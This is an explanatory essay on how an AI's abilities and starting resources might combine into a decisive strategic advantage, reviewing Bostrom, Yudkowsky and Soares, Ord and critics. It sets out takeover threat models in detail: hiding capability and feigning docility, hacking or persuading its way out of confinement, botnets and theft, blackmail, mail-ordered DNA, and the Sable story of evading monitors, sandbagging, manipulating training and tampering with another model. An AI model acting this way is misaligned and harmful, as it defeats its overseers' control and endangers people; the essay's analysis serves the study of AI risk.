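# How Cognitive Abilities and Starting Resources Combine to Give an AI a Decisive Strategic Advantage

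## What a decisive strategic advantage is

A decisive strategic advantage is a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term this way in *Superintelligence* (2014, p. 78), his book about the possible consequences of building machines much more intelligent than people. A state or a company might hold such an advantage, but Bostrom paid particular attention to an artificial intelligence (AI) acting on its own. He argued that an AI could start as only software and still come to dominate the world, because its abilities would let it acquire whatever it lacked. Others think much depends on the money, computers, helpers and authority the AI has at the start.

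Bostrom used "superintelligence" to mean a system that far exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive domains of interest. A chess program that beats every human player does not qualify, because it can do nothing else. A decisive strategic advantage is a position relative to everyone else rather than a level of ability, and a system could have either without the other. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Kaj Sotala's summary of his own book chapter, considers an AI that has only the abilities needed to take over the world. It would fall short of superintelligence, but people would still have reason to worry about it. *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's 2014 notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, describes the opposite case. All the copies of an AI program might together outperform the rest of humanity, yet the AI might hold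 no decisive strategic advantage because different parties could control different copies.

The third term is singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top and no external opponents. According to *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), the agency's powers would include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and controlling the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A dominant machine or a democratic world republic would fit this description, and a moral code that everyone followed and enforced might also fit. A world government would not fit if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth.

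Someone with a decisive strategic advantage can create a singleton but may choose not to. Bostrom's example in the 2014 book is the United States, the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. In those years it may have had a decisive military advantage, or the means to get one, but it did not conquer the world. Bostrom thought that the losses from a nuclear war, uncertainty about the outcome and the difficulty of holding a conspiracy together could restrain a human government, and that they would restrain a single AI system less.

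### Domination and destruction

The power to do enormous harm falls well short of the power to rule. Sotala observed that a person of ordinary intelligence could start a third world war if they had the authority to use a nuclear power's arsenal. That person would not govern what remained. Likewise, an AI system that destroyed most of humanity and perished in the same attack would not have gained a decisive strategic advantage.

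The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Decisive strategic advantage* suggests that domination has a higher bar than destruction because the holder of the advantage may have to be safe from every existing or future attack. A destroyer needs to succeed only once, but a ruler has to survive the response, make unwilling people obey, and prevent anyone from building a force that could reverse the result.

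Readers of Grace's notes disagreed on this point about the American case. One suggested that the United States could have bombed Soviet cities with its first few weapons, built more while its enemy was off balance, and dominated the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing a large part of its territory and army, and most of its manufacturing, in 1941 and 1942. This reader argued that losing some cities would not have crippled it and might have led it to overrun the rest of Europe. Neither claim can be tested, but an attacker that destroys a country's cities still has much to do to control the country if it goes on fighting. A third reader added that the Americans would have found domination very hard to keep.

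Sotala coined the term major strategic advantage for a lower threshold, meaning advantages "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". He counted a risk as catastrophic if it might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale and cause ten million or more deaths. Seth Baum's (2009) review of *Global Catastrophic Risks* reports that the book's editors, Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, had earlier set the threshold at roughly ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars in damage. Sotala's definition has no monetary alternative, so it could exclude an attack that ruined the world's payment systems but killed few people, while the editors' definition could include it.

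Anyone able to dominate the world could presumably also do harm on this scale, so anyone with a decisive strategic advantage also has a major one. The reverse does not hold, so evidence that an AI system could help to kill millions is weak evidence that it could take over. Sotala wanted the lower threshold because *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, the chapter he was summarising, covers dangerous abilities that could emerge anywhere between narrow AI and full superintelligence, and a definition based on world domination would miss many of them.

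In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, a paper for the Global Priorities Institute, Bales noted that much of the discussion has tried to establish that AI systems might soon seize vast power. In his view, this is not enough to show that humanity would lose its own power.

### Why the threshold moves

The threshold for a decisive strategic advantage depends on what everyone else has. The EA Forum entry points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Sotala made the same point about his lower bar, noting that how good an AI must be at biological warfare before it poses a major risk depends on how well the world can defend against biological attack.

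Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote in a passage he contributed to Grace's notes that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a technical lead will still do further research more slowly than the rest of the world unless its lead outweighs the difference in size. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a ten-thousandfold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he called conceivable but unlikely.

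One reader thought the requirement too strong, since a project need not match the whole economy if it can overpower the armies. Christiano answered that a thousandfold increase would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and that a very productive firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to start seizing other people's. He conceded that a sufficiently sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict, because the world was completely unprepared for one, but he would have been surprised if that were still true by the time human-level AI looked plausible. Much of the disagreement is about how prepared the world will be. The same skills and funds might give an AI a decisive strategic advantage in an unprepared world but not in a prepared one.

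In his 2014 book, Bostrom considered the limiting case of an agent with no intelligent opponents. He argued that humanity's present technology would already be enough if humanity were united, patient and careful about risks to its survival, because it could develop everything else it needed and eventually spread through much of the reachable universe. He thought one could even make this case for the humans of twenty thousand years ago, who had stone axes and fire. If so, the threshold is high mostly because other agents have abilities and resources of their own and will use them in opposition.

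### What a system starts with

Bostrom's definition covers "technological and other advantages" and is neutral about where they come from. A system might invent its way to a decisive strategic advantage, or its owners might hand it most of what it needs. The phrase starting resources refers to the second kind of contribution, whatever a system can use at the outset:

- Computers: the machines on which the system runs, and any others open to it. They determine how fast it works and how many copies can run at once.
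- Copies of itself: a laboratory prototype may exist once, while a product with many customers may already be running in thousands of places.
- Money: funds that the system can spend on computing, data, services or people.
- Network access: a connection to other machines, from a company's internal network to the open internet.
- Helpers: people or other programs that will carry out its requests, whether out of loyalty, for pay, or because it is their job.
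- Authority: permission to make decisions for a person or an organisation, so that others obey without needing persuasion. The officer in charge of a nuclear arsenal has a great deal of it.

A system also needs an actuator to affect anything outside its computer. An actuator can be as simple as a screen that a person reads. Robots, laboratory equipment and online bank accounts are more capable actuators. Several of the listed resources matter mainly because they provide actuators.

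Starting resources exclude money that a system earns or steals later and tools it has yet to invent. These result from its abilities, so counting them as resources would prejudge the argument. Bostrom used the term "indirect reach" for everything a system could come to do by first developing further abilities or tools, and much of his case rests on the claim that this reach is very extensive.

Even so, the line between ability and resource is blurred in places, especially with computing. Suppose an engineer moves a program that thinks like a human onto hardware that runs it ten thousand times faster. Bostrom estimated that it could then read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and he called such a system a speed superintelligence. The engineer would have made the system more capable by adding computing power, without changing the program.

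Copies also make it hard to separate an AI's resources from its abilities. Bostrom imagined a planet like Earth with a million times the population. If a scientist of Newton's or Einstein's calibre appears once in every ten billion people, the planet would have 700,000 of them alive at once, and he was willing to call its civilisation a collective superintelligence. An AI company that buys a million times as many processors might gain something similar, and its copies, unlike human scientists, could share one goal and exchange what they had learned. It would be accurate to say both that the company has more resources and that its system is more able.

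One usable convention is to count what a single copy can do with a fixed amount of computing and time as ability, and to count extra speed and extra copies as resources. This fits Bostrom's doubt that quantity can always replace quality. He suggested that an office building full of hack writers might never produce a novel as good as one by a solitary genius, and that some scientific or strategic problems might be beyond any number of lesser minds. If he was right, a million more copies would help enormously with tasks that divide into parts, but perhaps very little with others.

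It can also be unclear whether an AI's authority comes from its abilities or its resources. Sotala described an AI that officially only advises a corporation but in practice is in charge, because its advice has never been wrong and nobody wants to risk their job by going against it. Someone who had watched since the AI was installed would attribute its control to its judgement, while someone who arrived years later would see a system with a corporation's resources behind it.

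### One question and three starting positions

Whether an AI's attempt at world domination succeeds depends on its abilities, its starting resources and the opposition it meets. The main disagreement is over how far ability and resources are what economists call substitutes or complements. They are substitutes to the extent that more of one makes up for less of the other, and complements to the extent that a shortage of one limits the use of the other. Someone who expects a brilliant system to overcome any shortage of money or machines treats them as substitutes, while someone who expects it to achieve little without laboratories, staff and time treats them as complements.

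The three factors are hard to separate in practice, as another exchange among readers of Grace's notes, about the Spanish conquests in the Americas, illustrates. Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro each conquered an empire of millions in the sixteenth century with a few hundred Spaniards. One reader saw this as a decisive strategic advantage based on superior technology. Others pointed to the diseases the Spaniards unintentionally carried and the many local rebels who joined them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts about AI, replied that an AI could find human allies in the same way. The conquests therefore fit several explanations, and they cannot show which factor would matter most for an AI.

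Comparing particular starting positions makes the question easier to handle, and three of them cover most of the range.

A sealed system runs on a computer with no connection to any network. It has that computer's processing power and whatever data its developers loaded. It has no money or authority, and it can act only through the output that its operators read. It would also have to get past those operators. Writers on AI safety often describe such a system as "in a box".

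An online system starts with internet access but no money, staff or legal standing, and no computers beyond those it already runs on. It can read public information, send messages and use services open to anonymous users. Its developers may be trying to shut it down, and the owners of other machines have reasons to keep it out. In Sotala's account, an AI that escapes its creators must gather what it needs while evading them.

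An entrusted system works inside a company or a state that gives it computers, money and authority. Sotala listed reasons why people might do this or simply set an AI free: profit or competitive pressure, criminal or terrorist aims, ethical conviction, confidence that the system is safe, and desperation, as when someone is close to death. Employees carry out the system's instructions as ordinary work, and outsiders deal with it as they would with the organisation. Its possible opponents include its owners, who support it only while they trust it and can withdraw what they have lent. They also include rival firms, other governments and regulators, who can see that the organisation is growing more powerful even if they do not know why.

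## Bostrom's argument from six cognitive abilities

In chapter 6 of *Superintelligence* (pp. 91–104), Bostrom asked whether a digital superintelligent agent could take control of the world if it wanted to. The agent might be a sealed system or an online one.

Bostrom thought people dominate the Earth mainly because the human brain has a slightly wider set of faculties than the brains of other animals. Those faculties let each generation pass on what it has learned, so knowledge and technology accumulate. By one typical estimate, people now take 24% of the planet's new plant growth for their own use, though he noted that estimates run from 3% to over 50%. He inferred that any entity much more intelligent than people could be extremely powerful, because it would gather knowledge and invent things faster and plan better.

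The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that a large gain in intelligence need not bring an equally large gain in power. In *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's notes on this chapter of Bostrom's book, a participant asked why, if people became powerful by passing on culture, we should credit general intelligence rather than particular improvements in storing and communicating information. The answer affects which abilities to watch for in an AI, but it probably does not weaken Bostrom's case much, because he had already listed memory sharing among the advantages of digital minds. A billion copies of one program could merge their databases every hour, so that each would know whatever any of them had learned.

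### The six tasks

Bostrom listed six strategically important tasks and said that a system that sufficiently excels at one of them has the corresponding superpower. He used tasks because he did not think a single number could describe such a system. If researchers knew that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, he wrote, they would still have no idea what it could do, since it might only have special tricks for solving test questions. He also warned against imagining the AI as a brilliant but socially awkward person, and suggested comparing its advantage over humans to the gap between an average human and a beetle.

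| Superpower | Skills it needs | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Programming AI, research on improving minds, better ways for groups to acquire knowledge | The system can raise its own intelligence |
| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities, judging how best to reach a distant goal | Success at long-term aims; victory over intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Modelling people and societies, rhetoric, persuasion | Human supporters and what they can provide; release from confinement by its gatekeepers; influence over states and organisations |
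| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Computing power taken over the internet; escape from confinement; stolen money; control of infrastructure and military robots |
| Technology research | Designing and modelling advanced technologies, such as biotechnology and nanotechnology, and working out how to develop them | A powerful military force; a surveillance system; automated space colonisation |
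| Economic productivity | The varied skills behind economically valuable intellectual work | Wealth to spend on influence, services, hardware and other resources |

Money, computers, helpers and influence all appear in the right-hand column as things that ability produces, and gathering resources is not a separate superpower. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom's argument, pointed out parallels between the superpowers and the intermediate goals he expected most superintelligent agents to pursue, whatever they ultimately wanted. Intelligence amplification corresponds to cognitive enhancement, and technology research to technological perfection. Acquiring resources is another of these goals, but it has no single counterpart among the six superpowers because hacking, manipulation and productive work are all ways to achieve it.

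A full superintelligence would have all six superpowers. Bostrom was unsure whether a system could have only some of them for long, since building a machine with even one seemed to him as hard as building general human-level AI. Still, he could imagine a huge number of human-like digital minds that produced great wealth but planned badly, or an AI that designed molecular machines brilliantly and had no other talent. But he doubted the second example, because an engineer has to understand what users want, deal with unexpected faults and obtain materials, which may require a wide range of intellectual skills.

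### How one superpower leads to the others

A system need not begin with all six abilities, because it may be able to use the ones it has to acquire the others. An AI that is poor at persuasion but excellent at AI programming can build itself the skills it lacks. An AI that excels at strategy could arrange to become the system that programmers and computer scientists work hardest to improve. Bostrom thought that strategizing combined with social manipulation could also lead to all six.

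These routes depend on other people to different degrees. A strategist still needs engineers to do the work. A system with the intelligence amplification superpower works on itself, and each improvement makes it better at finding the next one. Bostrom gave this superpower a special place for that reason, and in chapter 4 he expressed the feedback as an equation:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence and dI/dt is the rate at which it rises. O, which Bostrom called optimization power, is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. R, which he called recalcitrance, is the difficulty of improving the system further. The design effort comes from the system itself, the project building it, and any work elsewhere in the world that contributes to it. Bostrom called the point at which the system's own contribution exceeds all outside contributions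 combined the "crossover".

If the system does all the work of improving itself beyond this point, devotes all its intelligence to it, and the difficulty stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially, because its rate of growth is proportional to its intelligence. In Bostrom's other illustration, improvement gets easier as the system gets smarter, with the difficulty R equal to 1/I, where I is the system's intelligence. A constant outside effort c then gives dI/dt = cI, and he set c so that intelligence doubles every eighteen months, roughly the historical pace of hardware and software progress. At the crossover, the system's own effort matches c, and growth follows dI/dt = (c + I)I. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and within 17.9 months of the crossover the system is a thousand times as capable.

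Bostrom offered both cases as illustrations and did not exclude a slow takeoff. Neither equation has a separate term for computers. Both set the system's contribution equal to its intelligence, however little hardware it has, so they can represent a shortage of processors only as greater difficulty. He acknowledged that a system might be hard to scale up if it began on an expensive supercomputer, and that growth would be slower if it depended on building new machines. Steadily falling difficulty is a strong assumption for a system that cannot get more hardware.

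Indirect reach also has no time limit. Bostrom put present-day humanity in the same class as a superintelligence in this respect, assuming that people will eventually build one. They differ in how soon they could develop the other abilities, and the delay matters a great deal if someone else can act in the meantime.

### The four phases of a takeover

Bostrom put the abilities in order by imagining a takeover in four phases. In the first, pre-criticality, scientists build a seed AI, a system able to improve its own intelligence. Programmers do most of the work initially, and the system does more as it gets better. The work draws mainly on human abilities. The project also supplies staff, computers and funds, so an AI that starts as only software already has an institution's investment behind it.

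Recursive self-improvement begins when the seed AI becomes better at designing AI than its programmers are. It acquires the intelligence amplification superpower and uses it to develop the other five. By the end of this phase it is strongly superintelligent, which Bostrom defines as vastly more intelligent than present-day humanity combined. Its resources are the computers and data the project has given it. Bostrom mentions no money, recruits or contact with the outside world in his account of this phase.

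During covert preparation, the system starts to acquire what it lacks. It makes a long-term plan with its strategizing superpower, hides how far it has advanced, and may pretend to be docile. If its developers have confined it to an isolated computer, it persuades them to connect it to the internet or hacks its way out. Once online, it can spread to more machines and earn or steal money for computing power and data. It can act in the physical world by hacking into robots and automated laboratories, or by persuading or paying people to act for it. Bostrom's diagram of the phases puts economic productivity in brackets, which suggests he regarded earning money as optional.

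Overt implementation starts when the system is strong enough to stop hiding, and by then it relies mostly on equipment it has built. Bostrom imagined that this phase might begin with a strike that eliminated humanity and any automatic defences, using a weapon the system had invented through technology research and secretly distributed. If the weapon could copy itself, the system would need only a tiny initial stock. The system might instead hijack political processes, manipulate financial markets or take over existing weapons, though he thought these methods might be unnecessarily slow. If it judged itself safe from interference, it might not attack people at all, and they might die because its construction projects had destroyed their habitat.

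In Bostrom's scenario, the system becomes superintelligent before it needs anything from outside, so by the time it has to persuade a guard or break into a network, it is far better at both than any person. If its progress instead stalled until it had a thousand more computers, it would have to get them while it was only somewhat cleverer than its programmers, and they might notice.

Bostrom also stipulated that the AI would not adopt a plan that people today could see was bound to fail. A critic therefore cannot refute the argument by finding a flaw in one particular plan. But the stipulation does not guarantee that a good plan exists. In an endnote, Bostrom allowed that a rational system might take a gamble that would probably fail, provided people today could not think of a better option that it had overlooked. A system that starts in a weak position might face that choice.

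### The brain and the hands

*Superintelligence* lists developments that could help an AI gain control of the world, including cloud computing, internet-connected sensors, drones, automated laboratories and electronic payments. Bostrom doubted that any of them would matter in the end, because a superintelligence's power "resides in its brain, not its hands" (p. 99). It would eventually need a way to act on the physical world, but he thought one obedient human accomplice would probably be enough to complete its covert preparation, as in a scenario by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which an AI orders DNA by mail. He added that the AI could communicate with the accomplice through an ordinary screen or any other means of conveying a non-trivial amount of information (p. 103).

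*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a summary of the book that reconstructs his reasoning as linked premises, overstates this claim. One premise is that a seed superintelligence has "the cognitive and physical means" to take control of all the Earth's resources. Bostrom gave his system only the cognitive means at the start, and argued that the physical means would follow.

An accomplice can order goods, receive parcels, and use laboratories and suppliers that thousands of other people built and keep running. Bostrom's remark about the screen concerns an environment that includes contemporary human civilisation. An accomplice in the year 1000 could have followed instructions just as faithfully, but would have had no laboratory to send an order to. Bostrom is therefore claiming that an AI needs very few resources of its own in a world that has plenty and lets strangers use them.

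Neither remark covers an AI of roughly human ability that has a screen and a helper while people are trying to stop it. The accomplice on page 99 helps a system that has already been through an intelligence explosion, and the screen on page 103 appears in a passage about what an agent could achieve without intelligent opponents.

Bostrom advised readers not to dwell on the details of any scenario, since a superintelligence could probably think of a better plan than any human. He reasoned that a scenario can at best set a lower bound on how quickly and efficiently a superintelligence could succeed. It sets that bound only if every step would work.

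### How good is good enough?

Bostrom's requirement for having a superpower is much higher for some tasks than for others (p. 104). In strategizing, social manipulation and hacking, a system's skill has to be high compared with that of the agents it faces, such as strategic rivals, the people it wants to influence, or computer security experts. In intelligence amplification, technology research and economic productivity, its capabilities have to substantially exceed those of the rest of global civilisation combined. *Superintelligence 8* applies the comparison with all of civilisation to all six tasks, which makes superpowers in hacking and manipulation look harder to achieve than Bostrom's wording implies.

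An AI can meet the requirement for hacking mainly through skill. To break into a bank's network, it has to outdo the people and software defending that bank, and security experts employed elsewhere make little difference. More copies would help because they could look for flaws in more places.

In technology research, however, the world's combined capability includes millions of researchers and their laboratories, computers and prototype factories. A mind without machines or laboratories cannot get more research done than all of these, no matter how good its ideas are. It would have this superpower only if we compared ideas alone and ignored the work of testing and building them.

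Bostrom's endnotes support the view that resources matter. In one, he wrote that a superintelligence's advantage may depend on its access to experimental apparatus where clever design and modelling cannot replace physical experiments. In another, he considered a specialised AI that earned its owners several billion dollars a year. He wrote that it would not have the economic productivity superpower, because its earnings would be about ten thousand times smaller than the rest of the world economy. He concluded that an AI would need to be competent at many kinds of work to increase world output substantially. It would also need enough computers to do all that work.

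The need for physical apparatus could limit how much faster thinking speeds up research. Suppose a project takes one month of thinking and nine months of experiments that nobody can speed up. A system that thought instantly would still need nine months. Better thinking might also reduce the number of experiments needed, and much of the disagreement about technology research is about how far it could.

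This creates a difficulty for the account of the four phases. Bostrom wrote that the system develops all the other superpowers during recursive self-improvement, when it may still be sealed inside a laboratory. By his own definition, it could not yet have the superpowers of technology research and economic productivity unless the project's equipment already let it outperform the rest of the world. It could have the skills, but they would become superpowers only once it had the resources to use them on a large scale. Few people would doubt that an agent able to out-research and out-produce the rest of the world could dominate it. The dispute is over whether the system would obtain those resources, and calling its skills superpowers in advance assumes that it would.

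Intelligence amplification raises the same problem less obviously, because the crossover is much easier to reach than the superpower. To reach the crossover, a system has to contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else contributes to it. If a small project works in isolation, the outside world contributes almost nothing, so the system only has to outdo a few programmers. To have the superpower, it must substantially exceed the combined AI research capabilities of everyone else. A system could therefore pass the crossover and still improve more slowly than its rivals.

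Bostrom's definition allows at most one agent to have a particular superpower at any time. In an endnote, he allowed a looser use of the word for two AIs that both far surpass humanity but not each other. The strict use is the relevant one for a decisive strategic advantage, because two such AIs might restrain each other.

### The wise-singleton threshold

Bostrom defines the wise-singleton sustainability threshold for an agent that faces no intelligent opposition or competition (p. 100). A set of capabilities exceeds this threshold if a patient agent that is careful about risks to its survival could use them to colonise and re-engineer much of the accessible universe.

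Such an agent could eventually build von Neumann probes, spacecraft that use material from asteroids and planets to make copies of themselves. A single launch might start the process. Bostrom calculated that probes travelling at half the speed of light could reach about 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> stars before the expansion of the universe carried the rest out of range. At 99% of the speed of light, they could reach about 2 × 10<sup>20</sup>. The agent could build error-correcting codes and repeated checks into the probes, so that copying errors would be extremely unlikely to change their goals.

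Bostrom drew the possible histories of such an agent as paths that lead either to extinction or to enormous capability. Below a certain level of capability, for instance with too small a population, a species soon dies out. Slightly above that level, the outcome depends on luck. Once the agent passes a higher level, the sustainability threshold, it will almost certainly go on gaining capability until it reaches some extremely high level. He thought the distance between the two levels might be rather small.

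Bostrom placed present-day humanity above the threshold because he thought a wise singleton could take its time. Natural dangers to humanity's survival are small over the relevant periods, so a united humanity could postpone synthetic biology, molecular nanotechnology and machine intelligence until it had improved its education, information technology and collective decision-making, and had reviewed its options thoroughly. He remarked that people lack this future "merely" because they are neither a singleton nor wise.

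The low threshold does not show that taking over the world is easy, because its definition leaves out opponents, and overcoming them is most of what a takeover involves. A large industrial country with today's technology would probably exceed the threshold by Bostrom's reasoning if it were alone on the planet, united and patient, yet no such country can now dominate all the others. Opponents also take away the time that his argument relies on. An agent could spend thousands of years learning to make better tools if it had no enemies, but with enemies it could lose everything before it finished.

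The threshold does support the narrower conclusion that an AI could make up for almost any initial shortage of technology if it somehow secured a long period without interference. Bostrom likewise wrote that absolute capability matters little above a minimum if nobody competes, but that power over humanity's future also depends on how an agent's capabilities compare with those of others whose goals conflict with its own (p. 99).

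### The conditions Bostrom stated

Bostrom did not claim that a superintelligence would take over in all circumstances. He thought that it would probably reorganise the Earth's resources to serve its goals, at least under these conditions (p. 99):

- The superintelligence has no intellectual peers.
- People have not arranged effective safety measures in advance.

He also assumed that the AI had no peers at the start of his takeover scenario (p. 95). He thought this plausible mainly because of the speed of the takeoff. In one example, two projects each need nine months to go from human-level AI to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader starts six months earlier, so it finishes when the follower is still three months short of the crossover. Bostrom thought that one project would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage in a fast or moderate takeoff, but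 he expected several projects to develop side by side in a slow one.

A system without peers may still have opponents. One member of the reading group imagined an AI that only traded shares but made trillions of dollars, giving its owners great power. Another replied that the world would close its electronic stock markets and go back to signing paper on a trading floor before it tolerated such dominance. The people who closed the markets would have to notice in time and have the authority to act, but they would not have to be as clever as the AI.

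The condition about safety covers measures developers take beforehand, such as isolating a system, limiting its abilities, installing tripwires that shut it down, or giving it goals that do not lead it to seek control. Several of these measures restrict the system's starting resources, for example by keeping it off the internet, on modest hardware, and away from money and staff. If Bostrom was right about the single accomplice, such restrictions would offer little protection once the system became superintelligent. They would help most if they kept it from becoming superintelligent by denying it the computers it needed to improve.

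## The view that internet access is enough

Bostrom imagined a system that starts with a laboratory's computers and argued that it could get everything else for itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose DNA scenario Bostrom borrowed, has defended a similar conclusion with fewer reservations. He and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone.

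In an online note accompanying the book, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that being on a computer connected to the internet "isn't much of a limitation". An AI could pay, blackmail, trick or ask people for help, much as some crime bosses have run their empires from prison. It could also do any job that a remote worker or hacker does from a computer. They attributed the opposite view to a "failure of imagination", because people don't picture the AI being even as resourceful as they themselves would be in its position.

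### The argument from human origins

Yudkowsky (2006) argued that guns and money are themselves products of intelligence, in reply to the common objection that intelligence is no match for either. Guns did not grow on trees, he pointed out, and mice do not use money. The argument appears in a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), his chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. "We invented the battleground on which we defeated lions and wolves," he wrote, although early humans had no great claws, teeth or armour and showed no sign that they would one day ride in tanks.

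Yudkowsky thought people underrate intelligence because they compare one person with another. They conclude from a starving professor with an IQ of 160 and a billionaire with an IQ of 120 that intelligence counts for little, overlooking that the billionaire's social skills also come from the brain and that a chimpanzee could not run a company. He argued that the difference between the village idiot and Einstein is tiny on a scale that runs from an amoeba to a human. If an AI were as far beyond people as people are beyond mice, starting without money might hinder it as little as lacking claws hindered early humans.

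The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), pointed out that humanity grew from fewer than a million individuals to decisive control over the future. He thought an AI would have two advantages that early humans lacked. Backup copies would make it effectively immortal, and it could turn captured money or computers directly into more copies of itself. He also argued that it would not need robots, because it could use words to get people to act for it. Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan gained control of large parts of the world by convincing millions of others to fight for them.

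The human example shows that a species can rise to dominance without starting with tools, but it is a poor guide to how an AI would fare against people. Wolves had no idea that humans were making weapons and could not have stopped them, whereas people understand computers and can switch them off. The human rise also took many thousands of years of trial and error, and faster thinking does not speed up every experiment. Ord's conquerors show that one person can climb from ordinary power to control of a continent, but not how often such attempts succeed, because few of the people who tried and failed are remembered.

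### Predicting the result without the moves

Sceptics often ask exactly what the AI would do. Yudkowsky's answer starts with a passenger whose friend is driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. The passenger cannot predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive. Similarly, someone might be confident that a very intelligent system would reach its goal without being able to describe how. Yudkowsky compared people in this position to a wolf trying to understand a gun.

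Ord's account of the board game Go supports the idea that experts can misjudge how far they are from the best possible performance. The best players had long thought that their play was close to perfect. Then AlphaZero, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, learned the game from scratch and far surpassed every human within eight hours. However, the rules of Go are simple and completely known, and a program can practise against itself as often as needed, but nobody can practise taking over the world in this way.

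The passenger's confidence also depends on knowing that a road to the airport exists, and the passenger knows this only because other people have made the trip. The dispute is over whether an AI has any way to get from an internet connection to world domination.

### Three scenarios

Defenders of the view have described possible routes but regard them as illustrations. Ord, like Bostrom, treated his as a "lower bound" on what is possible.

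Yudkowsky published the best-known example in his 2008 chapter. In it, an AI solves the protein folding problem, predicting the shape that a chain of amino acids will take, well enough to design proteins for particular jobs. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make DNA to order and deliver by courier. It then finds at least one person online whom it can pay, blackmail or fool into receiving the vials and mixing the contents. The resulting proteins form a crude machine that accepts instructions, rather like a ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. That machine builds better machines until the AI has molecular nanotechnology, the ability to construct things molecule by molecule.

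Yudkowsky imagined the whole sequence taking about a week. If the AI thought a million times faster than a person, it would have more than 19,000 years of thinking time in that week, and he expected that he could find a better plan himself given that long. He did not insist on nanotechnology. The AI would be looking for "rapid infrastructure", meaning any way to change the physical world quickly and on a large scale, and if one path were blocked it would take another. *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, presents the scenario as a classic answer to the question of how a program could gain control of physical resources.

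The early stages of Ord's scenario require no new science. The AI gains internet access and hides thousands of backup copies of itself on insecure computers. It then takes over millions of computers to form a botnet and steals from their owners' bank accounts. It recruits people with blackmail, propaganda or the stolen money. By this point, Ord wrote, it would be as powerful as a well-resourced criminal underworld and much harder to eliminate. He noted that human hackers and criminals had already done each of these things.

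He considered the next stage more speculative. The AI might take over most of the world's computers and run millions or billions of cooperating copies, or use stolen computing power to improve its own intelligence. It might invent new weapons or profitable technologies, manipulate the leaders of major powers, or have its human followers use weapons of mass destruction to cripple everyone else.

Yudkowsky and Soares told a longer story in their 2025 book. A company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable, which has long-term memory and performs better the more machines it runs on at once. Galvanic has Sable work on hard mathematics for sixteen hours, using 200,000 specialised processors called GPUs. By the book's estimate, a person would need at least fourteen thousand years to think as many thoughts. AI in Context, which made a video version of the story, quotes these passages in *Differences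 between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable's reasoning changes so much in the first hour that Galvanic's monitoring systems no longer reliably recognise thoughts of escape. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved maths problem, but holds back to avoid attention. It solves some easier problems in a way meant to make the next round of training strengthen the thoughts it wants to keep. Later, copies of Sable break into Galvanic, where the company is preparing a smaller model, and replace that model with a version they have chosen. Sable builds another version specialised in biomedicine, and a pandemic follows in several waves. A reviewer in The Spectator Australia described the disease as a laboratory-engineered "mega–cancer".

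Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in *Resources for Part II* that this story "isn't a prediction". They explained in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible course of events. Galvanic could plausibly have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, they wrote, which would have skipped much of the plot. They also made Galvanic fairly careful, to give Sable a challenge.

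The table uses Bostrom's names for the superpowers to describe the abilities. The last column lists people who could refuse, notice or intervene.

| Scenario | Step | Ability used | Resource needed | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail-ordered DNA | Design proteins | Technology research | Computers and scientific data | The AI's developers |
| | Order DNA by email | Social manipulation, if the laboratory asks questions | Internet access, money, commercial laboratories | Laboratories that screen orders |
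| | Find someone to mix the vials | Social manipulation | One helper and a suitable workplace | The helper, or anyone the helper told |
| | Make a first crude machine | Technology research | The delivered materials and the helper's continued work | The helper |
| | Build better machines | Technology research | Raw materials and energy | Possibly nobody, if it happened fast enough |
| Ord | Hide backup copies | Hacking | Internet access and insecure computers | Developers and computer owners |
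| | Build a botnet | Hacking | Millions of unsecured machines | Security companies and network operators |
| | Get money and recruits | Hacking, social manipulation | Online banking and people open to pressure or payment | Banks, police and the people approached |
| | Escalate | Any of several superpowers | Depends on the route: computers, laboratories, leaders or existing weapons | Governments, armed forces and the recruits |
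| Sable | Hide its ability and influence its training | Strategizing | 200,000 GPUs and Galvanic's training process | Galvanic's staff |
| | Escape and tamper with the smaller model | Hacking | A way out of Galvanic's network, and computers outside it | Galvanic's staff and the owners of those computers |
| | Build a biomedical specialist | Intelligence amplification | More computing, out of Galvanic's sight | Whoever supplied the computing |
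| | Cause a pandemic | Technology research | A laboratory and someone or something to work in it | Laboratory staff, DNA suppliers and health authorities |

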